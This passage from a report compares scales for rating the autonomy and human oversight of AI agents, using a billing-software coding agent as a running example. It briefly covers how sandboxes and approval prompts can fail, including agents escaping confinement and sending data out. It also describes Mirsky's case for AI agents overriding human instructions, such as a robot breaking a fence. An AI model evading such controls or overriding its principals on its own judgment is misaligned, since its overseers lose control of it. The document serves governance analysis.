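Feng and colleagues doubt that this is worth the risk in most cases, because small errors can accumulate when nobody corrects them. They see exceptions when the material is so complex that a person's interventions make the result worse, or when the agent works in a closed environment where it cannot affect the outside world. Both of their examples are research systems, and one, Voyager, plays the video game Minecraft. They do not say how monitoring tools should show users when to use the off-switch, or what should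 happen afterward.

The product placements date from June 2025 and are based on public releases and demonstrations, so they are more illustrations than measurements. The roles fit newer products reasonably well. Meta's Muse was awkward to place on the DeepMind scale, partly because its users' settings and a separate checkpoint determine when it asks for approval. In the user-role scheme, the same arrangement makes it a fairly clear case of the approver level, where users set the conditions for approval in advance.

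Other agents fall between two levels. Feng and colleagues describe an observer-level agent as one that does not need its user's involvement and gives the user no means of getting involved. An agent can meet the first condition but not the second. Coding agents may have an auto-approve setting, which lets the agent act without asking the user to confirm each action, while the programmer can still type a message to redirect it. If such an agent never asks for anything but accepts new instructions, the scheme has no level for it, because its user is not an approver but can do more than an observer.

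### How far autonomy is a design decision

The running task also provides the main argument for treating autonomy as a design decision. The model, tools, environment and request stay the same while the level goes from 1 to 5, so none of them can determine the level. Feng and colleagues add that a less capable agent can work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks.

The argument is strongest when a developer wants to reduce autonomy. Any agent that can repair and deploy the billing software unaided can also pause before it deploys, and a developer can enforce this with a fixed rule in the software around the model.

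Feng and colleagues overstate how far this departs from earlier frameworks, including DeepMind's. They say those frameworks suggest that powerful capabilities are useful mainly at the higher levels, but in DeepMind's framework, Morris and colleagues wrote that lower levels of autonomy may be desirable for some tasks even as systems become more capable. The real difference is that only Morris and colleagues forecast the capability needed for each level.

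Such a forecast is most useful when a developer wants to increase autonomy, but the separation is weaker in that case. If a developer removes every question and control from a poor agent, it becomes an observer-level agent by definition, but it will still write a poor report. The running task doesn't show this limit because it uses a frontier model, which could plausibly do the job at any of the five levels. A fairer test would repeat the task with a model that regularly invents references. The collaborator and the consultant might catch those references, while the observer would have no way to get them corrected.

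Capability also limits the choice of level in the middle of the scale. A consultant-level agent has to judge what its user knows, and an approver-level agent has to recognise a consequential action, so several of the questions that Feng and colleagues leave open are about ability. A coding agent might, for example, be unable to tell a harmless command from one that deletes customer records. Its developer could make it ask before every command, or let it run freely in a disposable copy of the system, but could not rely on it to ask at the right moments. A weak agent may therefore be acceptable at the bottom of the scale, and at the top under closed conditions, but not at the levels between, unless someone lists the dangerous commands for it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each gain in capability opens up the next level of autonomy.

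The paper's own evaluation method also makes an agent's level depend on its capability, since it assigns the level according to how little help the agent needs to reach a required score.

The separation of autonomy from the environment needs a similar qualification. Suppose a coding agent asks for approval only before deploying. In the disposable copy it has nothing to deploy, so it never asks, and the programmer has no more to do than an observer. On the live system it may ask several times a day. The agent's design is the same in both places, and so is its autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it, but the user's involvement is very different. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that changing an agent's tools or environment can alter how it deals with its user. For example, a new tool for changing a database creates more occasions for approval. Each autonomy certificate they propose would therefore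 cover only one technical set-up and one environment.

Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, take this further and deny that autonomy is a fixed property of an agent at all. By autonomy they mean something slightly different, namely authority over four matters: carrying out a task, splitting it into parts, starting new tasks, and changing how the team works together. They express the level as a function:

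Autonomy level = *f*(task, context, collaboration pattern)

The collaboration pattern covers who takes part, how they interact and how they reach decisions. The formula does not include capability, although Hasan and colleagues require that whoever performs a task has the capabilities for it.

Hasan and colleagues illustrate the formula with a tool in which several AI agents help a person write and rank software requirements. While one agent drafts the requirements, two others, acting as developer and tester, only make suggestions, which puts them at the second-lowest of five levels. When the team then ranks the requirements, these two agents each produce rankings that count towards the result, so both rise by one level, although nobody has changed the agents themselves. They worked this out by analysing the tool, not by running an experiment, but one clear case is enough to show that the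 same agent can have two levels.

Their example supports Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy does not follow from capability alone. It also suggests that designers choose a level of autonomy for an agent doing a particular task in a particular setting, more than for a product. Calling Devin level 4 is then shorthand for how people normally use it.

### The five roles and the ten-level list

The approver level looks much like Sheridan and Verplank's fifth level, at which the computer acts if the person approves. Feng and colleagues do not mention the resemblance. The reference lists in the PDF of their essay and in the version published by the Knight First Amendment Institute include neither the driving standard nor anything by Sheridan.

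The five user roles are indirectly linked to the older automation scales. Feng and colleagues write that they borrowed from existing human-centred views of autonomy, citing the DeepMind paper, which in turn cites both the 1978 scale and the ten-level list of 2000. Other writers have since connected the roles to the older scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, starts its account of autonomy with Sheridan and Verplank, continues through the driving levels and DeepMind, and then adopts the five user roles. This is a fair history of the idea of graded levels, but it isn't evidence that Feng and colleagues worked from the older scales.

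The comparison in the next table is therefore this reference's own and not theirs. It sets each role against the ten-level list.

| User's role | Nearest levels on the ten-level list | What the list lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 2 to 4 when the agent makes suggestions; 5 when it carries out one that the user accepts | Carrying out a command that the user thought of |
| Collaborator | None for the role as a whole | Dividing the work, editing it and taking it over |
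| Consultant | Roughly 5 for the plan; 7 for most of the work | Advice and preferences from the user |
| Approver | 5 for actions that need approval; 7 or 8 for all others | A rule for which actions need approval |
| Observer | 8, because the user can look at the logs | The off-switch |

When an operator tells the agent to summarise a study, the user has already decided what to do and the agent only carries it out. No line of the 2000 list covers this case, which leaves a gap in the operator's row. The first level of the 1978 wording does cover it, so the older version better fits the most ordinary use of an operator-level agent.

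Collaboration fits neither version of the list. Each level describes how much of a single decision the computer makes, but a collaborator and an agent make different decisions at the same time. In the running example, the agent reads articles and posts its findings in the shared document, which is about level 7. The user analyses the data alone, which is level 1. The average is level 4, where the computer suggests one option, but that describes neither the reading nor the analysis.

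The consultant's contribution is missing from the old list for another reason. On that list, a person can decide, approve, veto or receive information, but not give the computer information it lacks. A consultant does give information, such as which part of the economics literature is worth reading closely, and the agent may need it to do the job properly.

The approver level combines two of the older levels. An agent that asks before it logs in to websites but otherwise browses freely is at level 5 for logins and at level 7 or 8 for everything else. How much the user controls therefore depends on which actions need approval. One approver-level coding agent may ask before every deletion, payment and deployment, while another asks only for passwords. Both are at the same level, although the second poses a greater risk to a company that uses it on its billing software. The ten-level list is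 more precise here when applied separately to each kind of action.

The sixth level of the list, the veto, has no counterpart among the five roles. If the coding agent announces that it will deploy its repair in ten minutes unless the programmer objects, the programmer isn't an approver, because the agent will treat silence as consent. The programmer also has more control than an observer, who can only shut the agent down completely and cannot refuse one action while the rest of the work continues. A consultant can pause the agent, but Feng and colleagues do not require the agent to announce an action and wait before taking it.

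Other current scales include a level that the five roles omit, at which the system acts unless somebody stops it. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reproduces a four-level classification from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that places this level between a system that needs a person's approval and one that acts without any human involvement. The omission matters most when the user is away and cannot object.

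Hasan and colleagues had already mapped their own five levels onto Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, and they also ended up with ranges. An agent that carries out assigned tasks corresponds to levels 5 and 6, and one that also starts its own sub-tasks corresponds to levels 6 and 7. Both ranges include level 6, where the user can veto an action. Hasan and colleagues offer these ranges only as an aid to interpretation. A precise match is probably impossible, because Sheridan and Verplank wrote their levels for a single decision, whereas a user's role covers a whole working relationship.

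### Why the consultant and the collaborator change places

DeepMind calls level 2 the consultant and level 3 the collaborator. These names are in the opposite order in the user-role scheme because DeepMind's names describe the AI, while those of Feng and colleagues describe the user. The reversal doesn't reflect a disagreement about which level involves more autonomy.

A consultant gives advice while someone else runs the project, so an AI acting as a consultant has little autonomy, while an AI whose user is the consultant has a lot. "Collaborator" implies roughly the same middle level of autonomy whether it describes the AI or the user, because two people who collaborate are both collaborators.

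The rows below roughly align the two scales by who leads the work. This alignment, too, is an interpretation and comes from neither paper.

| Who leads | DeepMind: the AI's role | Feng and colleagues: the user's role |
|---|---|---|
| The person | 1, Tool; 2, Consultant | 1, Operator |
| Both | 3, Collaborator | 2, Collaborator |
| The AI, with advice from the person | 4, Expert | 3, Consultant |
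| The AI, with approval for some actions | No separate level | 4, Approver |
| The AI alone | 5, Agent | 5, Observer |

DeepMind makes finer distinctions where the person leads, while Feng and colleagues make finer ones where the AI leads, probably because the two scales were written at different times. In 2023 most people used language models as tools that responded when prompted, but by mid-2025 several companies were selling agents that worked for long periods and came back with questions.

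The shared vocabulary can easily cause mistakes. If a company allowed "consultant-level agents" to work on its billing software, a manager who had read the DeepMind paper would expect an agent that contributes when a programmer calls on it, while someone who had read Feng and colleagues would expect an agent that plans and makes most of the repair and consults the programmer along the way. The level number alone wouldn't help, since level 3 means equal partners on the DeepMind scale and an AI in the lead on Feng and colleagues' scale. Lassiter and Bent, who print both scales, state in each heading whose role the levels describe, and a company policy would need to state this too.

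The two scales differ at level 5, though both describe a fully autonomous AI. Morris and colleagues expect such an AI to consult people when appropriate, while Feng and colleagues give it no means of doing so. An assistant that works alone for a week and then asks its user one well-judged question could be fully autonomous in DeepMind's sense. In the user-role scheme, it would be at level 3 if it asked for advice, or at level 4 if it asked for permission.

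## Scales based on driving automation and on control of program flow

DeepMind's levels and the five user roles describe how a person and an AI system share work, while other scales rank the system itself. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt the driving levels to AI agents but grade autonomy as only one of four properties. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face rank systems by how far the AI model, rather than the programmer, decides what the program does next.

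### The driving levels adapted to agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions of an agent, published between 1995 and 2024, and drew four properties from them: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. By autonomy they mean the capacity to act without external direction or control. The control usually comes from a "principal", the person or group directing the agent, who may not be its user. For a driverless taxi, both the passenger and the remote staff who monitor the car count as principals.

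| Grade | What the system does | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, none | Acts only as told | Dictates every action |
| A.1, restricted | One automated task | Directly oversees everything else |
| A.2, partial | A range of tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3, intermediate | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4, high | All tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees the system outside those circumstances |
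| A.5, full | All tasks | Nothing |

As on the driving scale, the person no longer has to stay engaged the whole time once the system passes level 2. The analogy is weaker for the phrase "all tasks", which means all of driving on that scale but has no fixed meaning for an AI agent. A coding agent might do most of the work of repairing one test and hardly any of the work of maintaining a company's software, so its level depends on which job the assessor has in mind.

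The word "can" is also ambiguous, since it may refer to ability or permission. An agent that is able to deploy a repair alone but has to ask first could be at A.3 by its permissions and higher by its ability. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, object that scales modelled on driving often merge the two. At ExxonMobil they use one scale for what an agent is able to do and another for what the company allows it to do. An agent's level on the second scale cannot exceed its level on the first.

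### Efficacy, goal complexity and generality

Efficacy is an agent's power to affect its surroundings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it by how much the agent can change and the kind of environment it works in. A simulated environment is contained, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people, for instance by advising them. In a physical environment, it acts on material objects directly.

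| Environment | No impact, only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

A suggested measure of an agent's impact is empowerment, which runs from 0 to 1 and expresses how much the agent's actions can influence what it later senses. Impact would be classed as constrained if empowerment is below 0.33 and comprehensive if it is 0.67 or higher.

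One of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own examples shows a gap in their list of environments. They contrast an AI adviser that recommends share trades with an AI system that executes trades worth millions. The adviser works in a mediated environment, but the trading system has no obvious place in the list because it neither goes through a person nor touches a physical object. The same is true of a coding agent that deploys billing software. They offer the matrix as a rough guide and mention speed, scale and reversibility as possible additions.

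The other two properties have simpler scales.

| Grade | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No goal, so not an agent | No task in any domain |
| 1 | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | One goal that takes a more complex series of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | A complex goal split into fairly direct subgoals | Several domains that call on different abilities |
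| 4 | Many subgoals to balance and put in order, some of them hard | Most domains of human thought |
| 5 | All of this, plus forming new goals without limit and interpreting vague ones | Every human cognitive task |

Goal complexity can be approximated by the length of the plan a task requires, compared with what people need for similar work. Constraints make a goal more complex, so "repair the test without changing any customer's bill" is a more complex goal than "repair the test".

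### Two systems with the same autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded four systems. Two of them were AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, equipped with tools such as control of a web browser. These two have the same autonomy grade but differ in every other grade.

| | AlphaGo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3: chooses its moves alone; people start games and handle faults | A.3: carries out long series of actions without direct supervision |
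| Efficacy | E.1: affects only the game | E.3: works mainly through people, but can also act on other software |
| Goal complexity | GC.2: one goal, winning, by a complex route | GC.4: coordinates several objectives |
| Generality | G.1: Go only | G.3: several domains |

A regulator who looked only at autonomy would give AlphaGo and Claude the same supervision, even though a mistake by AlphaGo loses a game and a mistake by Claude may affect somebody's files or accounts.

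Each property is meant to inform a different decision. Autonomy bears on how closely people should supervise an agent, and efficacy on how strong the safety measures should be. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the agent is doing what its principal wanted. For example, a long plan full of trade-offs is much harder to judge than a summary, which people can compare with a good human one. Generality helps determine whether rules for one sector are enough.

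Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned the grades by their own judgment, and they say that reliable measures still have to be developed. Even the shared A.3 is debatable. AlphaGo needs no human help during a game, and it misses a higher grade only because people organise the match. A profile describes a system as deployed, so new tools can change the profile while the model stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask how much an agent must change before it needs a new profile, but they don't settle the question.

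They consider full autonomy (A.5) undesirable unless the agent's efficacy is wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and its alignment is robust. Mitchell and colleagues reject full autonomy outright.

### Who decides what the program does next

Program flow is the order in which a program carries out its steps. In ordinary software, a programmer sets this order in advance, including the conditions for taking each path. The documentation for *smolagents*, Hugging Face's library for building agents, defines agency as the influence a language model has on program flow. Mitchell and colleagues adapted its table into five levels, marked with zero to four stars. The last column of the table below applies these levels to the coding agent.

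| Level | What the model decides | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor, no stars | Nothing about the flow | The model explains why the test failed, and the program prints the explanation |
| Router, one star | Which ready-made path to take | The model judges whether the test or the software is at fault, and a script for that case runs |
| Tool call, two stars | Which tool to use, and with what settings | The model picks a search tool and the words to search for |
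| Multi-step agent, three stars | What to do next, and whether to continue | The model edits the software and reruns the test until it passes |
| Fully autonomous agent, four stars | What the program can do at all, since it writes and runs new code | The model writes a program to examine the billing records, and runs it |

In an earlier version of the table, published in Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), the person who loses control is the developer. The later paper has "human" in that column, and its argument concerns control that users give up. Developers and users can give up different amounts of control. A router's user may have no say in which path it takes, while the user of a code-writing agent may approve every script before it runs. The table measures how much a developer leaves to the model, which is different from how much the agent does without the user's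 involvement.

### The case that risk rises with the level

To connect the levels with risk, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports. They sorted the benefits and harms under fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how each would change as the model gained control.

Accuracy is a good example of this reasoning. Language models produce false statements that look right, and a model that calls tools may choose the wrong tool because of such an error. In a multi-step agent, errors accumulate because later steps build on them. Once the agent writes its own code, nothing in the program limits how far the errors can spread.

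Security is a more specific reason for stopping below the highest level of autonomy. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use and can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes new code can cause security breaches that developers did not foresee. Safety rules have the same weakness, because people write them for the actions they have thought of. Misplaced trust makes these problems worse, since people tend to believe a system that is usually right even when it is wrong.

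Some benefits also increase with autonomy, including assistance, efficiency and relevance to the individual user. Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control. Their analysis fits the more modest conclusion that the added harms outweigh the added benefits. It describes how harms could arise but gives no accident rates for the different levels.

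The paper closes with a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. The case supports keeping people in charge of grave decisions, but it is poor evidence for the scale. No language model controlled those computers, so they would rank no higher than a simple processor, yet they were dangerous because of what their output could set off.

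### The same agent in a sandbox

The most serious objection to ranking risk by program flow is that risk also depends on where the agent runs. Suppose the coding agent writes and runs a script that deletes every customer record. If it is working on a disposable copy of the billing system in a sandbox, an environment isolated from everything outside, the programmer can discard the copy and start again. On the live system, the company may lose its records. The agent has four stars in both cases because the model has the same control over the program.

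A system with few stars can also be dangerous. A router that chooses between opening and closing a valve in a chemical plant has one star but could kill someone. Zheng and colleagues similarly note that a coding agent's changes to a source-control repository are reversible because the repository keeps earlier versions, while commands to an industrial chemical process are not. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that reversibility depends on the action and what undoing it would take, regardless of who authorises it.

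*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of agents that write software from a person's description, also attributes the main security risks to an agent's permissions and the actions it can take in its environment. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes three tiers of access. In the first, an agent can only read. In the second, it can edit and test inside a sandbox. In the third, it has full access to networks, passwords and deployment. A person must approve the agent's actions only in the third tier.

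Mitchell and colleagues offer a possible answer in their text, which defines full autonomy more narrowly than their table. The table requires only that the model create and run new code, but the text adds "beyond predefined constraints", and a sandbox is such a constraint. This reading would also reconcile their position with the work of their employer, Hugging Face, whose *smolagents* supports agents that write and run code, with sandboxes to make them secure. However, if the sandbox determines whether an agent is acceptable, the danger depends on containment as well as program flow, and the table has no column for containment.

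A sandbox does not remove every risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that safety researchers worry highly capable agents could escape confinement. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* warns that an agent with unrestricted network access can send sensitive data out, and that approval prompts fail if the command or the files change between approval and execution. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) argues that a sufficiently safe environment is possible for software development, but not yet for general AI agents, and perhaps never. A personal assistant, for example, cannot work in isolation if it must send emails and spend money.

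The objection therefore shows that the star level alone does not measure risk, but the level still indicates how much containment an agent needs. A developer can test every path of a router, but nobody can list in advance all the programs that a code-writing agent might produce.

### Later arguments about full autonomy

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) also makes autonomy the basis for regulation, but measures it by the sequences of actions an agent takes on its own. For example, an agent might be allowed to take a set number of consecutive steps. One reason for this choice, which bears on the sandbox objection, is that an agent's actions are directly observable, while the state of its environment may not be. But "run this program" is a single action that can conceal almost any behavior, which is why Mitchell and colleagues single out agents that write code.

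Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) give twelve arguments for the claim in their title, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, and answer six counterarguments. They use three levels from a 1990 model of intelligent control: achieving set objectives, adapting to changes in the environment, and developing new objectives. They define full autonomy as the third level without responsible human oversight. A coding agent that writes its own scripts to repair the test it was given would not reach the third level, although it has four stars on the Hugging Face scale. Adewumi and colleagues consider even second-level autonomous weapons an existential threat if nobody oversees them responsibly.

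Mirsky (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that AI teammates obey too readily and should have more independence. Guide dogs learn to refuse a command to cross when a car is coming. Mirsky wants artificial agents to infer the plan behind an instruction, check it against standing goals such as the person's safety, and then propose an alternative, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the instruction.

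The guide dog is a strong example, but it gives little support to the case for full autonomy. A refusal to cross is only at level 2 of 5 on Mirsky's own scale, which is also adapted from the driving levels. Refusing to move is also fairly safe when the dog is mistaken. In Mirsky's level 4 example, a warehouse robot breaks through the fence around its work area to carry explosives away from a fire. This conflicts more directly with the position of Mitchell and colleagues, who want assurance that agents cannot override human constraints. Breaking through the fence would be valuable if the robot were right about the fire, but a robot able to make this exception could also make it by mistake.

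### What "level 5" means

The comparison in this part is original to this report. One example is a coding agent that repairs a billing test when a programmer asks. It writes and runs its own scripts in a disposable copy of the code, keeps a log, and needs approval only to deploy the result.

| Scale | The agent's level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-level list of 2000 | 8 in the copy, 5 for deployment | It logs its work, but deploys only with approval |
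| DeepMind's levels | 2 or 4 | It waits for a request, then leads the work |
| User roles | 4, Approver | The programmer only has to approve the deployment |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3 | It does most of the job, with input on the critical decision |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Highest of five | It writes and runs new code |

The driving levels do not apply because the agent doesn't drive. The other results range from the second level to the highest, even though the agent is the same in every row. The definition of Level 5 also varies between scales.

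| Scale | Meaning of level 5 | What a person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-level list of 2000 | The computer acts if the person approves | Refuse |
| Driving levels | The system drives wherever a human driver could | Choose the destination |
| DeepMind's levels | The AI is fully autonomous | The level's definition does not specify |
| User roles | The agent takes no user input after the request | Read the logs; switch the agent off |
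| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | The agent does all tasks without oversight or control | Nothing |
| Mitchell and colleagues (four stars) | The model writes and runs its own code | Anything from approving each script to nothing, depending on the set-up |

An agent can be at the top of one scale and low on another. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent, which does sums in the background, is at level 5 of the user roles if its user has no way to intervene. It gets at most two stars on the Hugging Face scale because it only calls a tool. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, its autonomy grade could be A.5 if sums are its whole job, or A.1 if they are one part of an accountant's job. An agent that writes scripts but runs each one only after the programmer agrees gets four stars on the Hugging Face scale, but could be at level 1 of the user roles if the programmer also plans the work.

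The definitions of the observer level and A.5 sound the most alike, but an observer-level agent remains under slightly more control than A.5 allows, because an observer can still read the logs and use the off-switch.

Lassiter and Bent state that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. This claim is defensible if full autonomy means doing every task without any oversight. But under the wording of Mitchell and colleagues' table, every coding agent that writes and runs its own scripts is already fully autonomous.

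## How real agents are given a level, and what the level decides

Lassiter and Bent's claim that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation conflicts with ratings published in February 2026. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025 and places several at level 5 of the user-role scheme, where the user only observes. Kevin Feng, one of the raters, also co-wrote the scheme.

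### Rating thirty agents from their documents

The Index includes only general-purpose public products that people can use without programming skills, and either the product or its developer had to be prominent. Agents also had to reach at least level 2, so the ratings can't show how common less autonomous products are. Staufer and colleagues equate this minimum with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's intermediate grade, at which a system does most tasks but relies on its principal for critical decisions. That description seems closer to an agent whose user is an approver than to one whose user is a collaborator, so matching levels across two scales is difficult even for people who know both.

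Seven of the authors recorded 45 items of information about each agent, including its autonomy level. They used documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers, and opened accounts where they could, but they ran no experiments. Each rater handled certain items for all the agents, which helps consistency, and at least one other author reviewed each entry. They found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 entries and resolved them by discussion. This low number is weak evidence about the reliability of the autonomy ratings, because many of the other entries are plain facts such as a price or a place of incorporation.

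In December 2025 the team sent the companies their draft entries and gave them four weeks to send corrections. Only 23% replied, and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. Most ratings therefore rest on outsiders' reading of what developers chose to publish. A manual can show which actions need approval, but not how often an agent asks for advice in practice.

| Kind of agent | Number | Overall rating | Individual ratings |
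|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 1 to 3 | ChatGPT, 1 to 2; ChatGPT Agent, 2 to 4; Claude Code, 1 to 4 |
| Browser | 5 | 4 to 5 | Perplexity Comet, 4 to 5 |
| Enterprise, during design | 13 | 1 to 2 | HubSpot Breeze, 1 to 3 |
| Enterprise, once deployed | The same 13 | 3 to 5 | HubSpot Breeze, 5 |

The overall ratings are less precise than they appear. Chat agents are rated 1 to 3, but ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, which both count as chat agents, reach level 4. The range better fits Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, the three assistants that Staufer and colleagues cite to support it. These assistants answer and then wait for the next message. For browser agents, their main evidence is that people cannot easily intervene once Comet or Browser Use has started. But the AI Agent Index website lists Browser Use as an enterprise product, and some browser agents stop for approval before payments or logins.

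At level 5, the top of the scale, the user is an observer who is supposed to have an emergency off-switch. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the agents, including HubSpot Breeze, although these agents run autonomously. If the switch is missing, and not just undocumented, users of these agents have less control than even level 5 gives them.

### One product at several levels

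Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spans levels 1 to 4 because its user can change how it works through its settings. In plan mode, it is much like a chatbot. With auto-approve on, it can plan and take many steps with different tools, though it still asks for clarification when it needs to.

In other chat products, the level depends on the task. Staufer and colleagues put ordinary chat at level 1 but "deep research", in which an agent works through many sources to write a report, at levels 3 to 5. ChatGPT Agent has a range of levels because the user and the agent can hand control back and forth during a task, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry.

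Enterprise agents get two ratings, one for the help an AI assistant gives while a person builds the agent and one for the finished agent at work. If an office manager builds an agent to answer customers' emails, an AI assistant may help the manager draw the workflow on a screen, and levels 1 to 2 describe that help. Later, a new email starts the finished agent, which may answer without anyone's involvement. The user is then hard to identify, because the customer who made the request may not know that the agent exists. To rate the finished agent, one has to treat the manager who set up the trigger as the user.

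The ranges are better than a single number for each product, which would hide all this. A company's security team needs the top of the range, because any employee might use that setting. Someone studying how closely people typically supervise agents needs to know which settings people choose. The Index has no data on that, although Anthropic has published some for Claude Code.

A wide range is also a hazard in itself. Staufer and colleagues point out that the same chat window may lead to a harmless answer or to an action on a website, and users may not foresee which. For example, a programmer who asks a coding agent why the billing test fails might want only an explanation, but the agent might change the program.

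### Reading the code

An assessor who can read an agent's code can check when the agent is set to ask for human input. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. Three researchers graded each application on five attributes without running it. The last column shows how many applications received the lower, middle and higher grades.

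| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools | Can run any code | 0, 2, 8 |
| Environment | Isolated, with limits on internet access, memory or computing power | Isolated from the host computer | Can reach the internet and the host computer | 1, 2, 7 |
| Orchestration | Fixed order of steps | Flexible, but with a limit on length | No limit | 2, 5, 3 |
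| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about stopping | Never consults the user | 2, 1, 7 |
| Observability | Dashboard or explanations for the user | Logs | No logs | 5, 5, 0 |

For the fourth attribute, the assessor looks up a setting called "human_input_mode", which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". The setting is direct evidence of a design decision, and a better model would not change it. The first two attributes are about what an agent can affect. Cihon and colleagues include this in autonomy, while Feng and colleagues would mostly call it agency or environment.

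The three researchers agreed fairly well. Cihon and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for the human in the loop, but 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, so the main setting for actions doesn't determine what an agent can do.

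Even a clear setting may mislead about an application's autonomy, because one agent may consult the user at every step while directing several others that never do. In two of the ten applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, a single sub-agent involved a person, while those that carried out the work did not. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They suggest the answer may depend on the kind of action the person approves.

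Outsiders can seldom use this method on commercial products, since 23 of the 30 agents in the Index are entirely closed source. It suits a company examining its own agents, or a regulator with a right to see the code. The method also shows how much a framework's defaults matter, since most of the developers kept AutoGen's default oversight settings. One application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that runs code in isolation.

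### Grading the tasks

A third approach assigns levels to tasks and then tests which tasks an agent can complete. *OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) grades 416 everyday computer tasks in 15 applications on a scale inspired by the driving levels. At level 1 the agent carries out single operations that the user dictates. At level 2 it plans a simple task under predictable conditions, at level 3 it must also handle surprises, and at level 4 it coordinates a complex job across several programs. A level 5 agent would offer help before anyone asked, but the benchmark has no level 5 tasks.

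| Level | Tasks | UI-TARS-72B, a model trained to use computers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 48.0% | 96.0% |
| 2 | 234 | 14.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 115 | 1.0% | 65.2% |
| 4 | 42 | 0.0% | 59.5% |

The model dates from early 2025, so its scores are no guide to current agents. The human scores are more useful. People succeeded at 96% of level 1 tasks and fewer than 60% of level 4 tasks because the level 4 tasks were harder, not because people were less autonomous when doing them. An agent that scored high at level 4 would be able to do work that needs little supervision, but it might still have to ask permission before every click.

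Chen and colleagues gave agents an action called "CALL_USER", which hands control to a simulated person when, for example, a website requires a login. A benchmark could measure user involvement by counting these calls, but the reported success rates only measure how often the agent finished the task.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, make the link with capability explicit. They measure a task's complexity, *k*, by the number of separate steps in its workflow. If SR(*k*) is an agent's success rate on tasks of complexity *k*, and *H* is the success rate that the assessor requires, then:

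Autonomy = max {*k* : SR(*k*) ≥ *H*}

Suppose *H* is 80%, and an agent completes 95% of one-step tasks, 88% of two-step tasks, 81% of three-step tasks and 60% of four-step tasks. Its autonomy is 3. Wang and colleagues call this a "capability boundary", and advise users to give an agent smaller parts of a job if it is unreliable at the whole. "Autonomy" here means what an agent can do unaided, not how much its designers let it do.

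### Assisted evaluation, step by step

Feng and colleagues consider code inspection a reasonable first check, but say it misses how an agent and its user interact. They also reject ordinary benchmarks as a measure of autonomy. They propose assisted evaluation instead, in which a person or another AI is available to help while the agent works. The assessor increases the help each round until the agent reaches a pass mark.

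They only outline the procedure, so the numbers in this example are invented. A company collects 50 faults in its billing software and requires a coding agent to repair at least 40 of them (80%).

1. In the first round the agent gets no help. It repairs 29 faults, or 58%. Had it repaired 40, it would be at level 5.
2. In the second round a programmer approves or rejects its actions and supplies passwords, as an approver would. The agent tries again after each rejection and repairs 36 faults, or 72%.
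3. In the third round the programmer also gives advice, for instance about which tax rule applies to an invoice. The agent repairs 43 faults, or 86%, and passes.
4. The assessor reads the programmer's log to check what kind of help it was. If the programmer only advised, the agent is at level 3. If the programmer rewrote some of the code, the help was closer to collaboration, which would mean level 2.

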